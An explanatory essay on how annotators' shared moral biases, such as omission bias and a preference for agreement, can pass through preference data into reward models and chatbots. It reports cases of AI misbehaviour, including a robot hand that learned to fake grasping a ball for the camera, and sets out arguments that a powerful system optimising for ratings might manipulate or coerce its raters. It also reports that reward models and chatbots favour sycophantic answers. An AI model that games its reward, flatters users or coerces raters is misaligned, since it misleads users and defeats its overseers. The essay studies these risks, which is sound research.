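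Discarding the labels furthest from the rest can reduce noise in an estimate, but if the labels are votes, it would disenfranchise people, including both annotators who preferred answer A. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two preference datasets that attributed fewer than a quarter of the disagreements to pure annotation error. They recommend publishing each annotator's label. When a system needs a single decision, they suggest following the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling but record the dissenting opinions.

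Most annotation would also be a poor election. Developers choose the voters, and may leave out the people whom a model will affect. As Fleisig and colleagues note, some people are better informed than others, and some face greater consequences. Voters also need to know what they are voting on. In one experiment they describe, annotators were less likely to say that clothing broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited, evidently because they considered what might happen to the wearer. But someone who rates the neighbour's blame may not realise that the rating could affect how a chatbot advises people about their own failures to help.

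Even if labels are treated as votes, a person can still be morally wrong by the standard of what they would endorse on reflection. Dale and Saad discuss a theory of this kind, constructivism, in which moral facts are whatever people would settle on if they reflected with full information, starting from their existing attitudes. Someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong would be mistaken if this reflection led them to give up the belief.

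Suppose 65 of 100 annotators rate the neighbour's blame at 60 and the other 35 rate it at 80, so the mean is 67. They then compare the two gate cases and hear arguments from both sides. Afterwards, 35 of the 65 lenient annotators move to 80, and nobody else changes. The mean is now 74, so the original mean was 7 points too low by the standard of reflection. Given the same labels, someone who is certain that the right answer is 80 would put the error at 13 points, and someone who considers the first vote final would put it at zero.

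Researchers can partly test this standard by asking people again after they have thought about the question. But people's answers may depend on how they reflect. Annotators might reach one view after hearing about the girl and the vaccine, and another after hearing about the two groups of five on the tracks. If people still disagreed after hearing every argument, there might be no single answer to measure error against.

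### When the dissenter is right

Whichever standard a developer adopts, the average label can be further from it than a dissenting annotator's label. Fleisig and colleagues trace some of the confusion to two meanings of "bias". If researchers treat the mean label as the truth, an annotator whose labels are far from it is statistically biased but not necessarily prejudiced. The annotator may belong to a community that the text concerns and understand its context better than the others do, in which case the mean label may be the one that reflects prejudice.

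Suppose four of five annotators mark a friendly post in African American English as toxic, while the fifth knows the dialect and marks it harmless. The majority vote records the post as toxic, and a measure of agreement makes the fifth annotator look careless. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, cite models that disproportionately made this mistake. They argue that majority voting can discard the judgements of those who know most, even on questions with objective answers. They add that people gain such knowledge through experience and critical reflection, not automatically by belonging to a marginalised group.

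Dissent alone therefore justifies investigating a label but not reversing it. In the toxicity example, a developer can ask a linguist what the post means, but for omission bias it is less clear whom to ask. The rural Tseltal speakers who judged harmful acts and omissions the same way would be outliers in a typical pool of annotators. Baron would say they had avoided a common mistake, while Kamm might say they had missed a real difference. The speakers' knowledge of local life doesn't settle whether Baron or Kamm is right, although the speakers' reasons might reveal considerations that other annotators had missed.

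### The case for keeping some biases

Dentella and colleagues question whether developers should try to remove cognitive biases from language models. They accept the common view that models should contain fewer social stereotypes, but argue that biases in reasoning can be useful adaptations that often lead people to satisfactory decisions. They also argue that a model without such biases is not neutral. In their example, a self-driving car is heading towards three pedestrians and could turn left to hit only one. A car biased towards inaction would hit the three, while a car without that bias would turn and hit the one. Choosing between these designs is a moral decision, even if an engineer describes it as correcting an error.

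As an alternative, they consider keeping the biases that work well in practice. But someone must decide what counts as working well, and the answer can vary between cultures and situations. Their article is a comment and reports no new experiment. Its central argument applies much better to omission bias than to choices that reverse with the wording, because a model can become more consistent about wording without taking a side between Baron and Kamm. The argument also applies to developers who do nothing, because training on the raw average is a moral choice too and favours the views of whoever supplied the labels.

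A developer might also have reason to want a model to apply the distinction when judging people but not in its own conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kamm's view that machines, like people, can violate a victim's moral status, so justifications that rest on that status may apply to both. Justifications that rest on the agent's personal point of view might not apply to a machine without subjective experience. Woollard's argument suggests a similar contrast. People may refuse to help in order to keep control of their own bodies and belongings, but a chatbot that fails to warn a user about a dangerous mixture of medicines has no obvious equivalent. Annotators' ratings of the neighbour's blame do not show which standard they would want the chatbot to meet.

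## Whether a learner can see past wrong labels

As well as memorising labels, a model learns patterns that predict the labels of many items at once, and this can make it more accurate than the labels it learned from. If models could correct for moral biases in this way, annotators' leniency towards the neighbour would matter much less. Experiments with wrong labels give some support for this possibility, but mainly for errors that cancel out or that the model can correct by some independent means.

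### Training on deliberately wrong labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added wrong labels to collections of correctly labelled images. The simplest collection, MNIST, consists of handwritten digits. For each correctly labelled digit, they added up to 100 copies with random labels. A neural network trained on this mixture still recognised 91% of new digits. With ten random labels for every correct one, a larger network sorted small photographs into ten categories with 85% accuracy.

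The network can learn from these labels because the right digit is still the most common label. A random label is right one time in ten, so with 100 random labels for each correct one, about 11 labels in every 101 are right, and each wrong digit gets about 10. The effects of the wrong labels roughly cancel, so with enough examples the network can learn from the small excess of right ones. It needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy with ten random labels per correct one, and 10,000 with fifty.

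Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that followed a pattern, using 20 noisy labels for each correct one. They made some wrong digits more common than others, for example by favouring those that a network most easily confuses with the right digit. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong digit was about as common as the right one.

With ten digits to choose from, the right one can be the most common label even if its share is small. If there are 20 random labels for each correct one, the right digit gets 14% of the labels and each wrong digit gets about 10%. When annotators choose between two answers, the right one needs more than half of the labels, and a bias that most annotators share can easily push it below that. In the earlier example, omission bias cut the share of labels for the stricter answer about the gate from 60% to 36%, so the wrong answer became the more common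 label.

*Trained Model in Supervised Deep Learning is a Conditional Risk Minimizer* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a classifier can represent any pattern and training has made its average penalty as low as possible, the probability it gives each label equals that label's share of the annotators' labels for the item. Suppose that 30% of the labels for a handwritten 3 are correct. If the errors are spread evenly over the other nine digits, each wrong digit gets less than 8% of the labels, and the classifier correctly answers 3. If all the errors are 4s, then 70% of the labels are 4, and the classifier answers 4.

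Real networks fall short of this ideal because their data are limited, and their predictions for each item depend partly on similar items. This helps them correct scattered mistakes. If a tired annotator rates a few stories wrongly, better ratings of similar stories outweigh the errors. It doesn't help when annotators make the same mistake in every story with a certain feature, as they do with omission bias. Rolnick and colleagues' experiments didn't test this case, since the chance of an error depended on the digit and never on the individual image.

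A better learner can copy such a bias more faithfully than a worse one. Suppose the neighbour and everyone like him deserve a blame rating of 80, whether they act or fail to act. Nine tenths of the stories describe acts, which annotators rate 80, and the rest describe omissions, which they rate 60. A model that can't tell acts from omissions fits these ratings best by always answering 78, the average label. A more capable model answers 80 for acts and 60 for omissions.

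| Model | Mean squared error against the labels | Mean squared error against the right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Crude: always answers 78 | 36 | 4 |
| Capable: answers 80 or 60 | 0 | 40 |

Training favours the capable model even though its moral judgements are worse. The model can identify omissions, which it must do to copy the bias.

### A systematic shift that cancels out

A more recent experiment seems to show that reward models can cope with biased labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a forerunner of HelpSteer3-Preference that uses the same scale from −3 to 3. Their method learns how large a difference in reward corresponds to each step on the scale, such as the step from "slightly better" to "better". They corrupted some or all of the training labels in two ways and tested the models on RewardBench, a set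 of answer pairs on which guessing scores 50%.

| Share of labels corrupted | Accuracy after "systematic shift" | Accuracy after random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

The systematic shift did almost no damage, even when it affected every label. It moved each label one step up or down with equal probability, so a label of 2 became 1 or 3 but stayed at 2 on average. Labels at the ends of the scale could move only inwards, which shrank strong preferences a little in both directions. Although the shift's direction was random, Afsharrad and colleagues say that it represents annotators who consistently overstate or understate their preferences, and that the learned steps absorb such biases.

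This noise is mild and random, the kind that averaging can reduce. A label of 1 could become 0 or 2 but never −1, so a slight preference could become a tie but could not be reversed. The result therefore provides little evidence about shared bias.

To imitate omission bias, the researchers would have had to move every label one step towards the more lenient answer. A slight preference for the stricter answer would then become a tie, and a tie would become a slight preference for the lenient one. This shift would not cancel out between the two answers or across the dataset, because it always favours the lenient answer. Adjusting the steps on the scale could not correct for it either, because the lenient answer comes first in some pairs and second in others. The reward model would fit such labels best by giving lenient answers higher scores.

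The decline under random replacement matches the digit experiments. A random label reverses a clear preference three times in seven. When three quarters of the labels are random, about 57% of the labels for such a pair still point the right way and 32% point the wrong way, so the labels still carry a usable signal. At that level of corruption, accuracy fell from 90% to 74% on safety questions and from 73% to 55%, close to guessing, on difficult conversations. Hard moral questions may be more like the difficult conversations, with a weak signal that noise can easily obscure.

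### Strong students of weak teachers

Researchers have also trained a capable model, the student, on labels from a less capable one, the teacher, as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises the original 2023 result, in which a GPT-4-level model trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level model closed a substantial part of the performance gap between them. The student did better than the teacher even though training rewarded it for matching the teacher's labels, including the mistakes.

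Researchers have offered several explanations. The student may be able to represent patterns that the teacher can't, or its training may penalise complicated solutions more heavily. Some explanations also depend on stopping the training early, before the student has fully learned the teacher's errors. If those are right, a developer who trained the student for longer on the same labels might lose the benefit.

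*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students of weak teachers still do worse than models trained on correct labels, and that wrong labels from a confident teacher can be especially damaging when the student later faces unfamiliar kinds of input. A shared moral bias could produce such labels, because annotators who nearly all agree look confident whether or not they are right.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that a student filters out some of its teacher's errors and inherits others, so the most accurate teacher isn't always the most useful. By this reasoning, an annotator who mislabels 20% of stories at random could be a better teacher than one who mislabels only 10%, all of them stories about omissions, because the student can average out random mistakes but may learn consistent ones as a rule.

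Most studies of weak teachers do not test this kind of rule. According to *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), they generally assume clean data, although in practice both the teacher and the data often have systematic biases. For example, in Waterbirds, one of the image collections the paper uses, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, so a teacher can score well by relying on the background. A student that can already recognize ducks could detect the teacher's error on a duck in a forest.

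It is less clear how a language model could notice that annotators are wrong about the gate. It would have to learn a less biased view of blame before it saw their labels. But it learned about blame from text by people who may have the same bias, along with some text by people like Baron who argue against it. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) give a reason for doubt in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. When they trained reward models on one kind of task and tested them on others, the models tended to prefer answers that imitated human cognitive biases and motives. The models also usually favoured text to which a language model assigns a high probability, which would help explain this, since people's mistakes are common in ordinary writing. However, the researchers tested models that are now old, and they did not test omission bias.

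### Predicting the rater or judging as the rater does

In item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that the best predictive explanation of human ratings also predicts the raters' systematic errors. This is correct as a claim about prediction. Xie and colleagues' theorem implies it for any error that depends on recognisable features of the item, and the capable model in the blame example illustrates it. It is harder to say what a trained model learns and how it will behave on items unlike those it trained on.

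The AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between a model that learns from human labels to predict which label a person would give and one that learns to reach the answer in roughly the way the person does. The two give the same result on ordinary items. In Christiano's example, they differ on a video that shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple. A model that looks for apples would not find one, but a model that predicts people's labels might answer "apple", since someone might take the money.

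In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano applies the distinction to a model that answers questions about the world, such as why Alice wired someone $1,000. Developers train it on questions that people can answer reliably, and hope that it will also answer honestly when it has information they lack. This could work, because honest reporting may be simple to learn. But a model that predicts what a person would say also does well on the training questions, and it does better than an honest model if the training answers contain predictable errors. It may also be easier to train if it already needs to predict people for other purposes, because it can reuse that ability instead of learning to put its own information into words.

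Christiano's distinction matters a lot for bribes but less for moral biases. A model that predicts raters' judgments will predict leniency towards the neighbour, and a model that judges as people do will also be lenient, because many people are. Judging as people do avoids only the errors that come from the rating situation, such as a bribe or a misleading camera angle. If omission bias is a mistake, avoiding it would require the model to judge as people would after reflection, and training on labels that record first reactions does little to encourage that.

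Models may also learn something that fits neither description. Clymer and colleagues gave reward models instructions that offered a reward for disobedience. One example was to name, without using capitals, an animal that barks, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient answer. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to recognise answers typical of a person on the internet, who might well want the money. The money was for whoever answered, whereas the bribe in Christiano's video was for the rater, so the models weren't necessarily predicting raters. But they still hadn't learned to follow instructions. Methods that drew on the models' internal representations did no better than chance on 6 of the 15 hardest tests.

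### How trained networks generalise

Some critics of item 20 accept that a perfect predictor would learn the raters' errors, but deny that this shows what real systems will do. How a trained network generalises depends on its design, its earlier training and when its training stops, and researchers can study these factors by experiment. The digit classifiers still worked with far more wrong labels than most people would have guessed, so it would be a mistake to assume that biased ratings must lead to disaster.

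In a well-known example of feedback going wrong, researchers in 2017 used human feedback to train a robot hand to grasp a ball, and the hand learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The critics point out that this system had learned everything from the feedback. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of human text, and RLHF then adjusts it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The critics think this makes extreme strategies, such as threatening the raters, much less likely.

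Those who share Yudkowsky's worry reply that human text also contains much about how to bribe, flatter and deceive people, so a model trained on it may exploit raters' mistakes more easily. They also doubt that a small change from the original model, as measured by the penalty, guarantees a small change in anything people care about.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a language model to write summaries that a reward model scored highly, and varied the strength of the penalty. As they weakened it, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. Moderate optimisation was therefore useful, and the penalty helped to limit the damage, but strong optimisation went wrong in the way the theory predicts. The worst summaries contained oddities such as "pls halp", which no rater had asked for. These were the reward model's own mistakes,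 so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a reward model accurately learns a bias that the raters share.

The critics are right that experiments have to settle how models generalise. But the more extreme scenarios are irrelevant to moral biases, because a chatbot can learn to excuse omissions through ordinary generalisation, without modelling its raters or trying to manipulate them. The penalty would do little to prevent this if the original model already tended to excuse omissions.

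### Whether noisy data could help

In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, describes a way poor data might be an advantage. He starts from the observation that networks trained only to predict their data often form recognisable concepts. Some, for example, have a single unit or a simple combination of units that responds to trees. Wentworth thinks this happens because the concept of a tree summarises the information about it that helps predict things far away, while details such as the exact bark pattern rarely help. He gives about a 70% chance that networks will form a similarly accessible concept of human values.

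Suppose developers then train such a model on human ratings, which are only a rough guide to what people value. With enough good data, the model could learn exactly how the ratings differ from people's values. But if the data are noisy enough, it may never discover the difference. The easiest way to predict the ratings would then be to use its own concept of human values "as a proxy for our proxy", in Wentworth's phrase, and the model might adopt that concept as its goal.

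A simplified calculation shows how noise could have this effect. Suppose the model's concept of human values predicts that 60% of people will choose the stricter answer about omissions, while in fact only 36% do. On average, each choice shifts the evidence towards the biased explanation by

0.36 × ln(0.36/0.60) + 0.64 × ln(0.64/0.40) ≈ 0.117

on a logarithmic scale. If the model starts out favouring human values by a million to one, because it already has the concept, the evidence has to reach ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. That takes about 120 choices. Now suppose that carelessness reverses 40% of the choices at random. The two explanations then predict 52% and 47.2%, each choice provides only about 0.0046, and it takes about 3,000 choices to reach the same point.

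More noise also makes it harder to learn anything else. The data have to be good enough for the model to learn that human values are relevant, but too poor for it to learn how people actually produced the ratings. Wentworth says there may be no such middle ground, and that for most training objectives even a little data would be enough to distinguish human values from the process that produced the ratings. He puts the chance of success at 10% to 20% if the model forms a simple concept of human values, and at about 10% overall.

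The middle ground might be wider for a narrow moral bias than for ratings as a whole. If only one comparison in a thousand concerned omissions, a dataset the size of HelpSteer3-Preference would contain about 40 of them, too few in the example to overcome the model's initial preference for human values. The many other comparisons could still teach the model to use its concept of human values. But the argument depends on that concept being free of the bias. If the model formed it from text in which people excuse omissions, the concept may already include the bias, and noise in the labels would then help preserve the bias too.

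The proposal also conflicts with ordinary practice. Developers collect several labels per item and discard outliers to reduce noise, which makes any remaining bias easier to learn. Few would stop doing this for a 10% chance, and Wentworth doesn't recommend that they do. He warns that developers who keep whichever system seems to work may select one that only appears to do what they want.

### When a wrong reward is catastrophic

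In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre, a writer on AI risk, asks Wentworth whether a reward model that learns the raters' mistakes would do harm only in proportion to them. Tyre accepts that the reward will be wrong in some places and that people will lose something of value there, but asks why a reward that is slightly off in a predictable direction would kill anyone.

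Wentworth answers that the word "bias" is misleading, because it suggests ratings that are roughly right everywhere. A reward of that kind would be fairly safe. Suppose the reward for every option is within e of its true value. Let a be the option with the highest reward and b the option that is really best. Then

value(a) ≥ reward(a) − e ≥ reward(b) − e ≥ value(b) − 2e

The system loses at most 2e by choosing a, however hard it searches. Wentworth worries that human ratings are wildly wrong in some situations, and that a system that searches hard for high ratings will seek out those situations.

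Wentworth begins with everyday examples. Someone who spends 95% of a day at a theme park in queues may find that queues make up only 30% of their memory of it. People underestimate how unhappy a long commute will make them, and overestimate the lasting effect of a serious injury. Mild optimisation for such judgements might produce a world where people say they are well off but don't enjoy their days much. Wentworth thinks the modern economy already does this to some extent.

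The catastrophic examples involve a far more powerful system that has learned to pursue the ratings themselves. If it aims at what a person would approve of after seeing a few pictures of the world, it could arrange what the pictures show and neglect or destroy everything else. A system that aims at the raters' button presses could lock the raters into suits that force their fingers onto the button. Wentworth expects training to encourage such aims, because pursuing the ratings earns more reward whenever ratings and human happiness differ.

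Tyre objects that raters would strongly penalise anything like the suits if it came up in training. Wentworth replies that a system with an accurate picture of its training would know that a simulated attack gets a bad rating from the real raters outside the simulation. Once the system could reach those raters, the same reasoning would favour the attack. Tyre suggests that the system might have learned a simpler aversion to hurting people before it understood the rating process, and might keep it. This would protect people only if the system generalised from particular injuries to a broad rule against violating people's bodies, but not so far that it treated the rule as just another way to earn ratings.

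By the end of the dialogue, Tyre accepts the argument as a good guess about very capable systems, but has given such arguments less weight since GPT-4, which suggested that AI will develop in surprising ways. Wentworth distinguishes two claims that readers of item 20 often confuse: that people would die if a very powerful system optimised hard for their ratings, and that training on ratings would produce a system that does this. Item 20 doesn't establish the second claim.

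Commenters on the dialogue argue that strong selection can still do some good when the reward is true value plus error. If the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an option that scores 6 points above average is expected to be 3 points better than average in reality. Nearly all of the gain can be real if extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, but if extreme errors are more common, selection mostly picks options with large errors. Another commenter replies that independence is unlikely, because the errors in a badly chosen reward depend on the situations in which it goes wrong.

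Some moral biases come closer than others to Wentworth's catastrophic cases. Suppose omission bias makes people count harm they allow as three quarters as bad as harm they cause. A system with this bias would let 13 people die rather than kill 10, because 13 × 0.75 is 9.75. However large the numbers became, it would let at most about a third more people die than it would otherwise have to kill. That could be a serious loss, and a chatbot could repeat it across millions of conversations, but optimisation can't increase the proportion. In many of these cases, Kamm would not regard the choice as an error.

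The error from scope insensitivity grows without limit as the stakes rise. A system that values saving 2,000 birds as highly as saving 200,000 would save only 2,000 for any small additional benefit, and it would do the same if the alternative were saving 200 million. This bias therefore fits Wentworth's description of ratings that are roughly right in familiar situations and badly wrong elsewhere.

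One commenter gives another moral example. If asked how much society should spend to save one child from leukaemia, most people would say that no price is too high, partly because any other answer sounds heartless. The commenter thinks that teaching an AI this answer would be lethal. A chatbot that repeats it in conversation does little harm, but a hospital that took it literally would soon run out of money for its other patients. The answer becomes lethal on a large scale only if a system takes it literally, controls enormous resources and nobody can stop it. Omission bias and scope insensitivity can distort a chatbot's advice without any of those conditions.

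## Biases measured in preference data and reward models

Researchers have found many biases in preference datasets and reward models, though they have mostly checked features that are easy to recognise, such as an answer's length, its formatting and whether it agrees with the user. Reward models sometimes favour features that people dislike, so a bias in a reward model doesn't always match one that annotators share.

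### Answers altered in one respect

In an ordinary dataset, it is hard to tell whether people prefer long answers or thorough ones, because thorough answers tend to be long. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated such explanations in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by changing one feature of an answer at a time. They tested length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the jargon version replaced a phrase about healthy blood pressure with one about "hemodynamic homeostasis", and the sycophantic version praised the user's "insightful question".

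A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Four reward models then scored the same pairs, and three chatbots judged them.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Disagreement exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness but was only about 15% for lists. The features' average correlation with people's choices was weakly negative (−0.12), while their average correlation with a reward model's choices was positive and stronger (+0.36).

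The training data offer a partial explanation. All four reward models trained on the same collection of preference pairs. In a sample of 2,500 of those pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Jargon may come with expertise in ordinary answers, so the annotators may have been rewarding the expertise. A reward model that learned to reward the jargon itself would then make mistakes on pairs where a rewrite added jargon but no knowledge.

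Counting only which answer scores higher also exaggerates the gap between people and models. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 54.4% preference corresponds to a score difference of only 0.18. But when two answers differ only in jargon, even that small difference decides the ranking, so a reward model that had learned the annotators' mild preference exactly could choose jargon in 100% of the altered pairs. The count shows which cues a reward model uses, but not how much weight it gives them.

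Lists differ because people liked them in the altered pairs too. In the training sample, when only one answer had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Of the five, this is the clearest example of a reward model learning a taste that people have, although that taste may be reasonable.

In pairs testing sycophancy, people chose the flattering answer about half the time. The reward models chose it at a similar rate, but disagreed with the majority on about 41% of individual pairs. The chatbots chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs, so a developer who replaced human annotators with chatbots might get more flattery. Written instructions may not prevent this. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports that a reward model fitted to the choices of Gemma, an open model from Google, rewarded sycophancy even though Gemma had made those choices under principles that discourage it.

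Bharadwaj and colleagues used only single questions in English, and these features may occur differently in practice than in their artificial rewrites. However, *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that state-of-the-art reward models still have biases, including one towards the writing style of familiar language models.

### Length and divided tastes

Length is the most familiar of these biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that preference labels slightly favour longer answers and that RLHF amplifies this bias. The paper adds that such biases are correlated, and it studies how length and sycophancy occur together in the answers of eight language models. A reward model can therefore learn to favour one feature from labels where annotators were responding to another.

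A slight average lean can also conceal strong, opposing tastes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared each pair of answers. After excluding pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference, it found that annotators preferred opposite answers in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Based on samples of these disputed pairs checked by hand, it attributed 38% and 44% of the disputes at least partly to length, with some annotators wanting more detail and others less. The lean that remains after pooling their labels is more like a narrow majority than a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

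### From a preference for agreement to a change in behaviour

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provides the best-known evidence that annotators reward agreement. The researchers used language models to describe the answers in 15,000 human comparisons by features such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user. Answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. The sizes of the separate effects are less certain, because the researchers had difficulty distinguishing agreement with the user's stated beliefs from agreement with implied ones.

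Shapira and colleagues work out how such a preference could change a chatbot. Suppose a user asks which country produced the most rice in 2020 and suggests India, when the right answer is China. Some of the chatbot's possible answers endorse the mistake, and others correct it. Only comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one can give either group a higher average score than the other.

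Shapira and colleagues measure the annotators' bias by averaging, over all mixed pairs, the log-odds that annotators choose the endorsing answer. This average, B, gives more weight to answers that the language model produces more often.

B can be negative even if annotators usually choose the endorsing answer. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time in nine tenths of the mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where the endorsing answer is absurd. Overall they choose it 54% of the time. But the average log-odds are

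0.9 × ln(0.60/0.40) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −0.09

The reward would therefore favour correction on average, because a few heavy defeats outweigh many narrow wins.

The next step is from B to the reward gap, the average score of endorsing answers minus that of correcting answers. If the annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the reward model has unlimited data and can represent any pattern, the gap is positive exactly when B is positive. If the reward model fits less well, Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker result:

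reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average error in the predicted probabilities for mixed pairs, and the true and predicted probabilities for those pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, the last term is about 0.22. A uniform 53% preference for endorsing answers gives a B of 0.12, which is too small for the theorem to guarantee a gap in their favour. A 56% preference would be enough.

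Finally, training moves the language model towards high scores. Let s be the share of endorsing answers before this training, and let β set the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If training reaches the best possible compromise between score and penalty, the share changes by

s(1 − s)(m_E − m_C) / (s × m_E + (1 − s) × m_C)

where m_E is the average of e^(reward/β) over endorsing answers and m_C is the same average over correcting ones. When β is large, so that the model can move only a little, the sign of the change matches the sign of the reward gap. When β is small, a handful of answers with exceptionally high scores can dominate the averages and reverse the direction. The factor s(1 − s) also matters. A model that almost never endorses the mistake has few endorsing answers for training to amplify.

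Shapira and colleagues attached wrong suggestions to factual questions and had a language model write 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers to each. When public reward models scored the answers, the correcting ones had a higher average on most questions, but the endorsing ones scored higher on about 30–40%. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, they kept endorsing answers more often on the questions where endorsement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

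They did not measure annotators' own choices, so the evidence for the first step comes from earlier studies. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake. If so, people who rated advice about their own failures to help might be especially poor judges of it.

### How much a small preference could grow

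In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The odds of one answer against another are therefore multiplied by

e^(reward difference/β)

Suppose a bias moves annotators from an even split to choosing the lenient answer about the neighbour 53% of the time. This corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.12. The bias then multiplies the odds of the lenient answer by e^1.2, or about 3.3, when β = 0.1, and by e^2.4, or about 11, when β = 0.05.

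The effect on a chatbot also depends on how often it would give lenient answers without the bias. The table's figures are for a bias that adds 0.12 to the score of every lenient answer and changes nothing else.

| Lenient answers without the bias | With the bias, β = 1 | With the bias, β = 0.1 | With the bias, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 3% | 10% |
| 10% | 11% | 27% | 55% |
| 50% | 53% | 77% | 92% |

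When β is 1, an otherwise evenly divided model is lenient 53% of the time, the same rate as the annotators. Smaller values of β exaggerate the annotators' preference. The omission bias in the earlier gate example was larger. It changed the reward difference by 1, which would multiply the odds by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

The same formula amplifies good judgement. If annotators would choose the stricter answer 60% of the time without the bias, a model that started out evenly divided would give that answer 98% of the time at β = 0.1. Subtracting 0.12 from the stricter answer's advantage lowers this to about 95%. A small bias has a large effect mainly when the two answers are otherwise nearly tied.

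These figures are not forecasts for a real chatbot. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, so a β value such as 0.1 has no fixed meaning without the scale of the rewards. The formula also describes the end point of ideal training, which a real training run may not reach. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who use the 53% example, say that the size of the effect in real systems still needs measuring.

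### Sycophancy before preference training

If annotators' preferences were the main source of sycophancy, it should rise sharply when developers train models on those preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three families of small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They compared each model after it had learned from general text and then example answers with the same model after preference training. Three separate tests measured how often the models abandoned a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's opinions, and flattered or indulged people who asked for personal advice.

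| Sycophancy before → after preference training | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agrees with opinions | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Indulges people seeking advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Sycophancy rose in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The example answers probably contributed more than the preference pairs. The models saw 7 to 43 times as many example answers, and in each family the four datasets with the strongest signs of sycophancy all consisted of example answers.

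This is good evidence against annotators' preferences being the main cause of sycophancy in these models, but it doesn't show that the preferences were harmless. In all three families, the chosen answers had stronger signs of sycophancy on average than the rejected ones, as judged by a pattern of activity inside the models. Other language models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers. Human preferences may have influenced the models through those answers, but Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence.

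This result suggests that looking for moral biases only in ratings can miss other sources. If a model already excuses omissions because of the text and example answers it learned from, perfect annotators at the last stage would have to undo that bias, and biased annotators might add little to it.

### Conditions that annotators share

Annotators may also develop a shared bias through their work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that prolonged distress leads annotators to favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without reservation and postpone advice. The distress could come from comparing answers to users who write about abuse or suicide, or from other work for the same contractor, such as moderating violent material. This bias would differ from sycophancy because it would not depend on what the user believes.

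Their shift from 50% to 53% is only an illustration. The measurements behind the proposal come from related jobs, mainly content moderation, where researchers and journalists have documented disturbing material, high workloads and little psychological support. Nobody has shown that annotators who compare chatbot answers are in a similar state, or that being in that state changes their choices.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe how to test the idea. If it is right, annotators' preference for validation should grow with their exposure to distressing material, although only companies with records of individual annotators can check this. In finished chatbots, the validating style should appear mainly in conversations about grief, loneliness or crisis. If a chatbot is equally warm about train timetables, a general taste for warmth is a better explanation. Even the predicted pattern would not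 be conclusive, since a developer may have designed the chatbot to respond to distress that way.

### Minorities in the average

Some disagreement among annotators follows social groups. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compared how well annotators' characteristics predicted their ratings in several datasets. Age strongly predicted ratings of toxic comments, and race strongly predicted ratings of politeness. The same characteristics predicted little in a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, even though its annotators disagreed a great deal. Moral disagreement could follow either pattern, so a developer can't assume that balancing annotators by age and race will balance their moral views.

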